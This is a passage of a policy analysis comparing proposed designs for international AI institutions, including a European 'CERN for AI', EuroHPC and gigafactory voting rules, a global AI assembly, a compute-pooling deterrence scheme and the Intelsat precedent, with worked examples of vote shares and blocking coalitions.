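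Segerie (2026), in *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, doubts that any version would be both useful and realistic. Segerie argues that merging the leading companies during a pause would improve safety, but that their chief executives have too much ego to agree. A new public laboratory would be easier to set up but would probably trail behind the companies. Segerie would rather have an international treaty with binding limits, followed by an inspection agency. The post does not name Brundage, but Brundage's gradual commitments answer part of this criticism, since no company would have to merge in a single move. However, a company's willingness to lend 1 per cent of its computing power is poor evidence that it would later hand over its most valuable secrets.

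Brundage's own later writing also casts doubt on whether the consortium could get far enough ahead. In February 2025, he argued in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1* that the United States would not have a monopoly on superhuman AI. A consortium that included China would differ from the United States acting alone, but his reasoning applies to any leader. Competitors typically matched OpenAI's advances within months, and within a few years at most, often at much lower cost. A consortium could expect a longer lead only if it held most of the world's computing power or kept its methods unusually secret.

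Brundage has since emphasized agreements between competitors more. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) called for an "AI deal" between the United States and China. In a chapter for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argued for baseline standards, verification and incentives, which countries could adopt without owning anything jointly.

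## A European CERN for AI with votes partly tied to investment

Brundage left the ownership, voting weights and commercial rights of his consortium open. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, has tried to fill some of these gaps for a European institution also nicknamed "CERN for AI". In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, proposed that Europe pool its resources for AI research as CERN does for physics. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues estimated the cost that year in *CERN for AI* and left governance to a second report. That report, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), proposed a board, a voting rule, classes of membership and a legal form.

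The institution would develop general-purpose AI that hospitals, manufacturers and governments could trust. It is less ambitious than MAGIC or Brundage's consortium, because it would not ban rival projects or need to overtake them. But CFG wants a structure that could one day develop the most advanced systems in the world, so the voting rules would have to work for decisions about those systems too.

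### What the money would buy

The 2024 estimate is €31.5 billion over three years, within a range of €30–35 billion. Members would buy about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" for €13 billion, connect them for €5 billion, and house and cool them on no more than five campuses for €6.5 billion. These three items make up the roughly €25 billion CFG assigns to data centres. Another €4.5 billion would pay 3,000 staff, €1.5 billion would go on energy, and €1 billion on other running costs.

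The stated assumptions produce this total, although two items are slightly off in ways that cancel out. Networking at 28 plus 15 per cent of the chips' price comes to €5.6 billion, not €5 billion. Running 470 megawatts of equipment at 80 per cent of capacity, with a further quarter for cooling and other overheads, would cost about €0.9 billion at the assumed electricity price, not €1.5 billion.

Under CFG's proposal, most of the money would come up front from the EU budget, national governments and private partners such as data centre companies. Companies could later fund particular research programmes, buy licences or rent spare computing power. CFG doesn't say how much each source would provide, so nobody can work out any member's share.

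According to CFG's figures, AI chips last about four years on average, so members would have to replace most of the equipment soon after the first budget ran out. The blueprint does not specify whether votes tied to investment would depend on everything a state had ever paid or only on its current payments. Counting all past payments would let founders keep votes for chips they had long since scrapped, but counting only current payments would mean that a state could lose influence whenever its government cut the budget.

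### A board of governments

A Member Representative Board would have ultimate control. Each state would nominate one political representative, and a supermajority would have to approve each nominee. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer political representatives to scientists or industry leaders because AI is becoming a geopolitical matter, and they would rather have governments exert influence openly than covertly.

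The board would appoint and dismiss the Executive Director, set the terms of membership, and approve major decisions to scale up or release models. It would receive quarterly reports but stay out of daily management. CFG worries that governments with a lot of influence over programme funding would favour projects that help their own industries. Two groups of independent experts would advise the board, one on whether the institution is keeping to its mission and the other on scaling and release. Companies could also advise but would have no vote.

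Votes on the board could be "partly weighted" by each country's investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. CFG does not specify how large the weighted part would be, what majority a decision would need, or which decisions count as major.

The European Commission might also have a seat, with a tie-breaking vote. This vote would rarely decide an outcome, because exact ties are unlikely when votes depend partly on investment. It could matter only on minor questions that need a simple majority, since a proposal that needs two-thirds of the votes fails with half.

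The rule for approving representatives could cause more trouble. It lets other states reject an unsuitable nominee, but a blocking minority could also use it to keep a member's seat empty during an unrelated dispute. CFG doesn't say whether a state without an approved representative could still vote.

CFG suggests a double majority for strategic decisions, including those on expansion. Supermajorities of both the full members and the founding members would have to agree, at thresholds the founders would negotiate later. The separate founders' vote would make no difference until other countries joined, because all the full members would at first be founders.

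Suppose 33 founders have one vote each, 17 more countries later become full members, and a proposal needs two thirds of both the full membership and the founders. It then needs 34 of the 50 members and 22 of the 33 founders. Twelve founders can block it, although they are only 24 per cent of the members and could not block it in the full membership count alone. The 17 newcomers can also block it if they all vote against it. The rule protects the founders' original aims, as CFG intends, but it makes changing course harder each time a group of countries joins. CFG does not specify whether investment would affect the founders' count.

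CFG expects these rules to change as AI improves. A "Responsible Governance Plan" would list capabilities that trigger new checks, such as wider security clearances or more centralised control. Agreeing on the triggers in advance is sensible, because governments would otherwise have to redesign the institution during a crisis. But the voting rule for the most dangerous models might then differ from the one members accepted when they joined.

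### What full and partial members could do

The founders would be the EU countries, the other members of the European Economic Area (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), and the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. CFG chose the last three for their money and their AI researchers. Full members would pay substantially more than partial members and meet stricter standards, possibly including some on democracy and the rule of law.

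| Participant | Vote | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Founding members | Yes, with a second count on strategic decisions | All research, including security-sensitive models |
| Later full members | Yes | The same |
| Partial members | No | Less sensitive research and products that run in the cloud |
| Companies | No, but they may advise | Licences and joint programmes, after screening |
| Universities and businesses from non-member countries | No | Particular programmes, under strict security |

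The division depends on keeping the sensitive research secure, since a partial member's lack of formal access would matter little if it could steal the best models. In the 2024 report, CFG proposed security levels 3 to 4 on RAND's scale for this research, one or two levels below Brundage's target, and accepted that the institution might later need level 5.

An existing member would guide each applicant through admission, and the members would then vote on whether to admit it. They could also suspend a member's voting rights, restrict its access to technology or expel it for reasons such as passing on technology without permission or deliberately obstructing the mission. Members could use these sanctions against a state that votes for delay while its own secret project catches up, a problem Brundage raises. But the sanctions rule would also need to protect states that voted no out of concern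 for safety, and CFG doesn't specify the majority needed for a suspension.

### How a real Joint Undertaking counts votes

At CFG's request, the nonprofit The Good Lobby compared possible legal forms and recommended a Joint Undertaking, a body under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union that can combine public and private money. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which provides Europe with shared supercomputers, is one example. CFG cites it as a precedent for weighting some votes by investment, so the EuroHPC statutes are a good guide to what "partly weighted" might mean.

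Under the 2021 regulation, which EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, publishes in full, the Commission casts half of all the votes on EuroHPC's governing board on the Union's behalf. It cannot split them. The states divide the other half in a way that depends on the decision:

- On administration, including the administrative budget and the choice of director, every participating state has an equal vote. A proposal needs the Commission and at least half of the states' votes.
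- On plans to buy supercomputers and the choice of who will host them, only EU states vote. A proposal needs the Commission and 55 per cent of those states, with 65 per cent of their population.
- On tenders for a particular supercomputer, or its sale, states vote in proportion to what they have contributed to that machine. A proposal needs 75 per cent of all votes.

Suppose that states A, B and C from the earlier example provide 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the states' contributions to one supercomputer. In the table, "all votes" includes the Commission's half.

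| Decision | Votes in per cent (Commission / A / B / C) | Smallest groups that can pass it | Members that can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The director's appointment | 50 / 16.7 / 16.7 / 16.7 | Commission and any two states | Commission |
| A tender for the supercomputer | 50 / 25 / 15 / 10 | Commission and A, or Commission, B and C | Commission |
| The same tender, if A takes over one percentage point of the contributions from B | 50 / 25.5 / 14.5 / 10 | Commission and A | Commission and A |

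The Commission supplies 50 of the 75 percentage points needed to meet the threshold, so the states need to supply only 25, which is half of their own votes. In the last row, B and C have paid 49 per cent of the states' contributions but cannot affect the result. Without the Commission's votes, A would need B's agreement to reach 75 per cent, as in the first version of this example.

A CERN for AI modelled on EuroHPC's statutes might differ from CFG's description in two ways. First, CFG offers the Commission a tie-breaking seat at most, while EuroHPC gives it a veto over everything. The Commission could reasonably ask for the same veto if the EU budget paid a large part of the cost. Second, CFG wants non-EU founders to be equal partners. Under EuroHPC's rules, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada could vote on the tenders for a computer they had helped to pay for, and on its sale, but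 not on the overall plans for buying computers or on who would host them. To get what CFG describes, the founders would have to negotiate different statutes on both points.

"Partly weighted" could also mean that every vote combines equal shares with shares based on contribution. If the three states divided half of the votes equally and half by contribution, without the Commission, A would have 41.7 per cent, B 31.7 and C 26.7. Any two states could then pass a simple-majority decision, so A would lose the veto it has with 50 per cent when votes depend on contribution alone. If decisions required 75 per cent, all three would have to agree, and C would gain a veto. EuroHPC's approach and this one both fit CFG's wording, but they give the largest investor very different amounts of power.

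EuroHPC has a rule for valuing contributions other than money, a problem that Brundage's plan left open. A state's contributions in kind count towards its votes only if an independent expert or auditor has certified their value beforehand. This rule would help with buildings and electricity, but it would be harder to apply to a research secret, whose value an auditor could not easily check against a market price.

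### Licences, patents and dividends

CFG's first idea for sharing profit was a shareholder system. Juijn and colleagues wanted it to benefit smaller countries while still encouraging larger ones to invest more. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, an article from the same year, Reddel and Pataki described dividends from commercial models and suggested that members could reinvest the revenue or use it to lower tax bills. Neither text gives a formula for sharing the profit.

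The two aims conflict. If the members divided half of a €1 billion profit equally and half by investment, A would receive €417 million instead of the €500 million it would get if all the profit were divided by investment. C would receive €267 million instead of €200 million. A might accept this in return for secure access to the models or a data centre on its territory, but the smaller dividend would give it a reason to invest less.

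The 2025 blueprint no longer describes a shareholder system. Instead, the way the institution earns money would depend on how dangerous its models are. At first, the institution would publish most models openly, which would help European start-ups but bring in no licence fees. If a model were too risky to publish, screened companies could get its weights in return for funding research programmes. If sharing the weights were also too risky, the institution would run the model itself and sell access. CFG thinks income from selling access could exceed the cost of the research programmes and make new forms of benefit-sharing possible.

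Under this plan, the models with the most serious security risks might be the most profitable. The board would approve their release, and the states with the most votes might also expect the largest dividends. Equal votes on release decisions would weaken this conflict of interest, although every member would still gain something from a sale.

Companies that pay for a particular programme could receive part of its intellectual property. For example, a drug company might help fund an AI model for its field and share the rights to the result. CFG doesn't suggest what fraction would be fair when the company pays for the programme but taxpayers pay for the data centre.

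The legal form also makes dividends harder to pay. Under the rules for many existing Joint Undertakings, which Petropoulos and colleagues cite, the body keeps any surplus until it closes, unless its governing board decides otherwise. An equity share would therefore not automatically entitle a member to a yearly payment. At EuroHPC, the board decides each year how to use the income from commercial services, and only the Commission and the EU states vote on it. If a CERN for AI kept that rule, the Commission could block any dividend, and Canada could contribute billions without a vote on how the profit was used.

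### The gigafactories that Europe is building instead

In January 2026 the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) gave EuroHPC a different task by creating a legal basis for "AI gigafactories", large data centres for training and running very large AI models. Every national delegation voted for it, according to a notice from the Council of the EU (2026).

The Union pays up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and one or more states must at least match this. A consortium, which will usually include companies, pays the rest and all the running costs. For equipment worth €4 billion, the Union and a single state might each pay €680 million and the consortium €2.64 billion.

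EuroHPC owns the Union-funded part of the machine for at least five years. The hosting agreement, a contract between EuroHPC and the consortium's coordinator, sets out who owns the rest. The Union and the states receive computing time in proportion to their payments, so a 17 per cent share could mean use of the whole machine for about two months a year. Alternatively, the Union can promise to buy computing time of the same value, in which case it owns none of the equipment.

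Voting takes place at two levels. EuroHPC's board selects the consortia, and each selection needs the support of the Commission and of 55 per cent of EU states that together have 65 per cent of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy have about 47 per cent of that population, so together they could block a selection, which they could not do in the Council.

For decisions about the public body that supervises a particular gigafactory, the states' half of the votes is divided according to what each has paid towards it, and the threshold is again 75 per cent. If only one state has paid, it and the Commission must agree. If two have paid in a ratio of 60 to 40, the Commission and the larger contributor can together pass any decision.

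The consortium manages the site and needs the supervising body's approval only for major changes of ownership or finance, a significant change of purpose, and access agreements with foreign entities that raise security concerns. This is nearly the reverse of CFG's plan, in which governments would decide and companies would advise.

The call for seven gigafactories opened on 30 July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). The EU hopes for more than €10 billion of public money and another €20 billion from private investors (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*). These figures fit the regulation, since 34 per cent of €30 billion is €10.2 billion. But Stan (*Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, 2026) put the amount committed at only about €1 billion. Stan also noted that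 the chips would still be American, so the owners would depend on suppliers in a country that has no vote in the project.

The total planned investment in the EU's AI gigafactories is about as much as CFG wanted for its own institution. However, the EU would spread it over seven projects, and about two thirds would come from private investors. In September 2026, when the gigafactories had reached the tender stage, Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* questioned whether they would make Europe more independent. It quotes the tender, which describes a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model" with an investment of at least €4–5 billion per site. Ownership and voting rights in each gigafactory depend on which consortia win and what their hosting agreements contain.

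### RAISE and the missing research institute

Gigafactories provide computers but employ no central team of researchers. The Commission launched a separate research initiative, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), as a pilot in November 2025. The Centre for Future Generations had urged the Commission, in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, to make RAISE the research half of a CERN for AI. RAISE would have its own laboratory, competitive salaries and independence from the Commission, perhaps as another Joint Undertaking.

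CFG also wanted RAISE to become the main user of the public computing time at the gigafactories. If RAISE received all of the Union's time at seven sites of equal size, it would have about 1.2 gigafactories' worth of computing. It would get less than that, because the regulation also promises free access to public bodies, small companies and others. The time would also be spread over seven machines, which is awkward for a single large training run.

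CFG's submission contains no equity shares or voting weights for RAISE. The Commission's programme for AI in science has so far consisted largely of calls for research grants, and winning a grant does not give a researcher part-ownership or a vote. States would have to turn RAISE into a separate legal body with members before they could own and govern it jointly.

### Is any of this a CERN?

Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, think that the Commission has taken the name without the substance. In an opinion article for Science Business, they accuse it of "playing with words" when it describes the gigafactories and its AI-for-science programme as akin to a CERN for AI. They attribute CERN's success to six features:

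- an international treaty;
- independence from industry, single countries and the Commission, with public funding only;
- both a scientific and a political delegate from each member state;
- large and stable funding over decades;
- a single physical centre;
- scientists who come from all over Europe and later return home.

The gigafactories do badly on this test because companies run them and they have no single centre. CFG's institution would do better but still fail several conditions, since it would accept private money, have only political representatives on its board and rest on an EU regulation rather than a treaty. The easiest missing feature to add might be a scientific delegate from each country, who could help the board judge whether a model is safe.

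CFG's main argument for a Joint Undertaking is speed. EuroHPC began work ten months after the Commission proposed it. According to Seifert, who defends CFG's work in a blog post, CERN took almost four and a half years from the first public speech to full ratification. But these periods start at different stages. In Seifert's timeline, governments began writing CERN's convention in 1952, a little over two years before they finished ratifying it. More recently, the Commission published its plan for the gigafactories in April 2025 and opened the call almost 16 months later, even though EuroHPC already existed. A Joint Undertaking is probably still faster than a treaty, but the advantage is smaller than CFG suggests.

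According to Seifert, the AI researcher Toby Walsh had objected to the CFG authors' lack of academic credentials. Seifert replied that CERN owed more to persistent organisers such as the physicist Edoardo Amaldi than to the famous names attached to it. This is a fair reply, but it does not address the voting weights and thresholds that the blueprint leaves open.

Hoos and Irgens make a stronger case when they ask for a treaty to secure long-term funding. CFG also wants lasting commitments and cites CERN, whose members it says promise at least seven years of funding. But any member of EuroHPC can leave with six months' notice and then owes only what EuroHPC had already approved or incurred. If a CERN for AI copied that rule, a large investor that lost a vote could threaten to withdraw its future payments, whatever its share of the votes.

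## Designs based on an open assembly and on pooled computing power

CFG would tie some votes to how much a state pays. Two less well-known designs start instead from an open assembly and from pooled computing power. Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian activist and entrepreneur, wants states to convene an assembly to write a constitution for AI. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, which builds on MAGIC, would put most of the world's frontier computing power under one organisation and give member states the means to shut it down.

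### An assembly open to every state

In April 2024, Guerreschi summarised his plan in the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs"*, a response to the nonprofit's call for designs of global AI institutions. A few diverse states would start the process and attract others until there were enough to hold the assembly. The assembly would create an intergovernmental organisation to build and share the most capable safe AGI and ban unsafe AGI. This organisation would define "safe" as a measurable level of catastrophic risk, and might keep exclusive control of one or a few of the most capable systems.

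Guerreschi and Savio, in *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*, take the American constitution as their model. Delegates from five states met at Annapolis in 1786 and called for the convention that drafted the constitution the following year. It took effect once nine of the 13 states had ratified it. Guerreschi and Savio would make the new charter binding once 65 per cent of the participating states had ratified it, but they do not specify whether it would bind the rest. The American constitution bound only the states that ratified it, and Rhode Island did not do so until 1790.

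Guerreschi does not specify in any of his texts how many extra votes powerful states would receive. The submission lets all states join "on equal terms", but also offers AI superpowers "substantial more voting weight" as a compromise. A month earlier, he and Savio had suggested equal terms for the United States and China, or "moderately higher decision-making power".

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative published a fuller voting rule on its website in 2024. Votes in the assembly would depend primarily on population and GDP. Members would have to bring literacy and internet access to nearly all their citizens by a set date, and the influence of GDP would gradually fall to zero. Citizens would directly elect 20 per cent of the delegates, and another 5 per cent would be chosen at random. Governments would presumably choose the remaining 75 per cent, although the rule does not specify this.

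It also leaves open how to combine population with GDP. If each counted for half and every country took part, the three most populous countries would have roughly these shares:

| Country | Population | GDP | Votes at first | Votes once GDP no longer counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 26% | 15% | 4% |
| China | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| India | 18% | 4% | 11% | 18% |

The United States would lose almost three quarters of its votes over time, while China would lose none. For the United States to keep 15 per cent of the votes, each American would eventually have to count about four times as much as anyone else. That bonus might persuade an American government to join, but it would be hard to call the terms equal.

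### Admitting a member to the assembly

Guerreschi's design seems to let states join without a vote by existing members. *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* (June 2024) keeps participation open to all states at every stage.

The United States and China are exceptions. Either may join at any time, but its participation remains suspended until the other joins too. This protects each from joining an organisation that its rival ignores, but it also lets each block the other's participation by not applying, without paying anything or accepting any rules. The initiative does not specify whether a suspended superpower would have to contribute money or obey the ban on unsafe AI.

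Open admission could also make the founders lose control. In March 2024 the initiative consulted the United Nations missions of four African and South American states, which by its count together had 120 million people and a GDP of $1.4 trillion. If those four had founded the assembly and India had then joined, with population and GDP counting equally, India would have about 83 per cent of the votes and could pass anything that needed a two-thirds majority. The initiative promises early members extra votes, but only temporarily, and doesn't say how many.

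### A laboratory financed like a power station

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* proposes that a joint venture of states and companies build the AI, and puts the initial cost at $15 billion or more, less than half of CFG's estimate for Europe. Most of this would come from project finance, common for power stations and toll roads, in which lenders and investors expect repayment from the project's own income. Sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and private financiers would provide the money. States and companies would contract in advance to buy or license what the Lab produced, which would make its income more predictable.

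An AGI project is still a poor fit for this kind of finance. The Lab might have to stop work for safety reasons, and the plan does not specify who would then repay the lenders. The plan's growth figures are a bigger problem. The initiative expects the $15 billion to grow five- to tenfold every year unless much more efficient AI designs appear. It also expects the Lab to become financially independent within three to four years. After three years, fivefold growth would bring the sum to almost $1.9 trillion, and tenfold growth would bring it to $15 trillion, about half the yearly output of the United States.

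Ownership and votes would be partly separate. Private funders could receive shares that carry a right to profit but no vote. Member states would manage the Lab, and they and their citizens would receive dividends and some control. AI companies that contributed staff and intellectual property would get a share of revenue and permanent access to the Lab's core technology. The first seven states and AI companies to join would have temporary financial and decision-making advantages. The plan gives no percentages for these groups.

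The non-voting shares are meant to stop private money from influencing the Lab. However, the same text seeks early investments of $50,000 to $300,000 and promises those investors "decision-making influence". Unless that influence ended before the Lab began work, it would defeat the purpose of the non-voting shares.

The initiative sets no voting rule for approving a large training run, so nobody can tell which states could pass or block one. It also sets none for the much graver decisions to relax the requirements for keeping AI under human control or to deliberately release a superintelligence. It allows for the possibility that the organisation might one day do either if it concluded, after wide consultation, that this was best for humanity. If votes were allocated by population and a simple majority were enough, a handful of the most populous countries could make these decisions for everyone.

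### Later versions and their critics

In July 2024 Guerreschi's nonprofit moved the project to a new body, according to the Trustless Computing Association's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI*. The new version was more generous to powerful states. In *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, Guerreschi (2025) offered the United States, China and other powerful states more say in writing the treaty and also "more power and wealth" when members shared the benefits. He again gave no figures.

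In late 2025 the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI turned from recruiting states to persuading the people who influence President Trump's AI policy, hoping that Trump and Xi Jinping would lead a treaty together. The change might remove the problem of waiting for both superpowers, but two governments that had already agreed on a treaty would have little need to let an assembly of smaller states write it.

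The voting rules have received little outside scrutiny. The Coalition for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative (v.3)* (2024) repeats the weighting by population and GDP and lists 40 individual signatories, including Akash Wasil, who co-wrote the follow-up to the MAGIC paper. The signatures show some support for the general approach, but the call contains no formula for the signatories to assess.

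The objections to Guerreschi's 2026 forum post *Persuading Trump of a proper US-China-led AI treaty* concerned the campaign rather than the institution. One commenter argued that Trump was likely to keep rejecting treaties, as he had before, and that AI companies could spend far more on influencing him. Guerreschi replied that Trump could be moved by things other than money, and that low approval ratings made him easier to persuade. Another commenter, who planned to donate, doubted that an odd and poorly connected group could win over powerful people. Guerreschi pointed to more than 85 meetings during an American tour in October 2025, including 23 with officials at AI companies. The meetings are good evidence of the coalition's access, but weaker evidence that it can persuade the people it meets.

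### Pooling the chips

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would let about 30 per cent of its members switch off a dangerous data centre. Its author doubts that inspectors could keep track of AI development spread over many sites. Instead, an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would concentrate most of the computing power used to train and run frontier models in a few monitored locations, beginning with existing data centres. It would track new chips from the factory and monitor what the AI systems at its sites did in the outside world.

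Only those sites could carry out AI research that uses more than a set amount of computing. The author estimates another threefold gain from better use of finished models, on top of the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency. To keep covering the same capabilities, the organisation would therefore have to lower its limit to roughly one-eightieth in two years, and its monopoly would soon extend to much smaller projects.

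A body with this much to do would need to act quickly. Under the proposal, it would therefore begin with "streamlined" decision-making like that of the European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC), in which France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg placed their coal and steel industries under common rules.

### The rule that the ECSC used

Under the 1951 Treaty of Paris, a High Authority of nine people ran the European Coal and Steel Community. They could not take instructions from any government, and they decided by majority, so five of them could bind companies in all six countries. A parliamentary assembly could dismiss all nine with a two-thirds vote.

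For some major decisions, such as production quotas during a slump, the High Authority also needed the assent of a Council, where each government had one vote. Four votes were enough if at least one came from a state that produced a fifth or more of the Community's coal and steel by value, which only France and West Germany did. If the votes split three to three, the High Authority could resubmit its proposal, which passed if both France and West Germany voted for it.

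Neither France nor West Germany could block a proposal alone, but together they could. In 1959, when unsold coal was piling up, the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC) asked the Council to declare a crisis so that the Authority could impose quotas. France and West Germany both opposed the request, and the Council refused it. The ECSC could therefore act quickly only when its largest producers did not object.

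The strategy borrows the ECSC's strong executive, its check by governments and its parliamentary power of dismissal. It does not adopt the Council's voting thresholds or suggest others. If the IOCCR applied those thresholds to computing power instead of coal and steel, the United States might be the only member with more than a fifth of the total. The Council could then give no proposal its assent without the American vote, and the rule for breaking ties could never apply, because it requires two such states.

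### Approving a large training run

The strategy does not specify how the executive would vote on a training run. It allows member states to impose a pause against the executive's wishes, through a vote by "a sufficiently large minority". It gives no figure for this minority, so the table uses the 30 per cent suggested for the off switch. The table also assumes that the IOCCR has the ECSC's six original members.

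| Rule | Who could approve the run | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive alone, voting like the High Authority | Any five of nine officials | Any five of nine officials |
| Executive with the Council's assent, as in the ECSC | Four states including France or Germany; or those two and any third state, after a tie | France and Germany together; either of them with two other states; or the other four together |
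| Executive alone, with a pause at 30 per cent of members | Any five of nine officials, unless enough states object | Any two states, or any five of nine officials |

The third rule is closest to what the strategy describes, and it protects small states far better than the ECSC did. Belgium and Luxembourg together could stop a run that the other four members wanted, because a run continues only if more than 70 per cent of members support it or abstain. The strategy gives no rule for ending a pause. If the same minority could renew a pause indefinitely, it could stop the work for good.

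The author suggests that the organisation could start with as few as three members: Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Each would be a third of the membership and could halt everything. Membership would be open, and the aim is for the United States and China to join, but the strategy includes no procedure for admitting them. The ECSC required a unanimous Council vote to admit a new member, so under its rule Luxembourg could keep the United States out.

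### Who would own the hardware, and who could seize it

The strategy gives the organisation "control" of the computing power without specifying who would own it. Companies own most of the relevant chips. The organisation might buy them, lease them or regulate their use, and these options would have very different costs. As trust grew, states would regain control of more of the computing power to run approved systems. The strategy includes no equity shares and does not explain how it would compensate the companies.

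European precedents differ on ownership. The Treaty of Paris left the ownership of mines and steelworks unchanged, so the High Authority governed them without owning them. Euratom, the nuclear community that the same six countries founded in 1957, formally owned the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civilian industries, while the holders kept the right to use them. The Euratom model would give the IOCCR a legal claim to the chips, but it would not prevent the host country from sending soldiers into a data centre.

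The author accepts that the organisation's ordinary penalty, restricting access to its models and computers, would be useless against a state that had seized the machines. Members would therefore rely on remote off switches in the chips and perhaps on destruction mechanisms installed in advance. As a last resort, any state with the means could destroy the site with missiles, which is why the data centres would be far from cities.

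This last safeguard is very unequal, since Luxembourg would have a vote on the off switch but no missiles, while France could act without anyone's approval. The safeguard would also come too late if the host had already copied the model weights elsewhere. The plan works best against a host that needs the seized site for a long time, and worst against one that has secretly prepared a second site.

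### The author's answers to objections

The strategy also seems to have had little independent criticism. Its author thanks three people for feedback, invites comments on a longer draft, and answers readers' most common questions. Most of these questions concern the plan for getting reluctant countries to join. European states would warn that developing AI past certain thresholds outside a cooperative framework could lead to sanctions, then sabotage, and eventually missile strikes.

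One objection is that a missile strike could start a nuclear war. The author replies that Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without nuclear retaliation, and that France's own arsenal would deter an American response. Neither point is very reassuring. Ukraine was already fighting an invasion, so Russia's restraint is weak evidence of how the United States would react to a French attack in peacetime. Fear of nuclear war should also deter France from striking first if it would deter the United States from retaliating.

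Readers also asked whether an agreement would take a decade. The author notes that the ECSC began work a little over two years after the Schuman Declaration, the French proposal of May 1950. But West Germany gained a great deal from the ECSC, which replaced Allied controls on its heavy industry. The United States is under no such controls and would be giving up a lead. The author replies that the United States would lose even more from a chaotic race. That may be true, but an American government would have to believe it before agreeing.

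The threat may also come too late. The author guesses that France is unlikely to start applying such pressure before AI systems have automated much of AI research, which is one of the thresholds the warnings are meant to protect. The author expects that a country such as the United States would need more than three to five years after AGI to gain a decisive military advantage, which would leave time to respond. If it took only one year, the leading country might be able to ignore the warnings before they had any effect. The author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

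## How Intelsat divided shares and votes, 1964–2001

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, had to build the system it governed, whereas the European Coal and Steel Community governed mines and steelworks that already existed. From 1964 until 2001, Intelsat's members jointly financed and ran a global network of communications satellites under written rules that specified exactly how to divide the costs, ownership and votes.

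Intelsat's interim agreements, signed in 1964, gave the United States a majority of the votes. The definitive agreements that replaced them in 1973 ended that majority.

At first an American company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), managed the system. Congress provided for it in the Communications Satellite Act of 1962, and it was established as a privately owned corporation on 1 February 1963, according to COMSAT (1978). Telecommunications carriers held half of its shares and the public held the other half. The American president appointed three of its 15 directors. COMSAT also represented the United States in Intelsat, so Intelsat's manager was also its largest owner.

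### Why the United States wanted partners

In early 1964 the United States was the only country that had developed and launched communications satellites. A position paper for US diplomats, printed in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, estimated that European countries were several years from launching any with their own rockets. COMSAT also had little need for foreign money, since it raised $200 million from investors that June.

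Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the American government nonetheless committed to a joint system. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, and a global network that served poor countries would be a quick, visible success in the contest for those countries' loyalty. The likely alternative was a private system owned by AT&T, which dominated American telephone service and would probably have concentrated on the busy routes to Europe.

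The United States could have launched the satellites alone, but it needed other governments' cooperation to provide the service. States had to agree on which radio frequencies to reserve for space. A telephone call by satellite also requires an earth station at each end, so foreign governments had to build stations or allow Americans to build them.

The need for partners limited what the United States could do with the system. In the spring of 1964, the Defense Department was negotiating with COMSAT to share the planned satellites. Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join a system with half its capacity reserved for the American military. The armed forces eventually set up their own satellite system.

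### The opening shares

Under the interim agreements, a single percentage, called a quota, set each member's share of the costs, the satellites and the votes. The members owned the satellites directly, in undivided shares, so Intelsat itself did not yet own anything.

The quotas reflected each country's expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. According to Forethought, the estimates included international calls and domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure because of calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. Soviet officials complained at talks in Geneva in June 1964 that this method gave the United States control and took little account of television. The American delegation answered that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

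The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reproduces both 1964 agreements, with the opening quotas of 19 prospective members in an annex. The middle column below applies these quotas to the planned cost of $200 million. The last column shows the quotas if new members took the full share that the founders left for them.

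| Member | Opening quota (%) | Payment towards $200 million | Quota after full dilution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | $122.0 million | 50.6 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 | $16.8 million | 7.0 |
| France | 6.1 | $12.2 million | 5.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 | $12.2 million | 5.1 |
| Canada | 3.75 | $7.5 million | 3.1 |
| Australia | 2.75 | $5.5 million | 2.3 |
| Italy | 2.2 | $4.4 million | 1.8 |
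| Japan | 2.0 | $4.0 million | 1.7 |
| Switzerland | 2.0 | $4.0 million | 1.7 |
| Ten other European members | 5.7 | $11.4 million | 4.7 |
| Newcomers | – | – | 17.0 |

The annex gives the opening American share as 61.0 per cent, and the 19 quotas add up to 100 only with that figure. Forethought gives 60.1 per cent, probably because someone swapped two digits.

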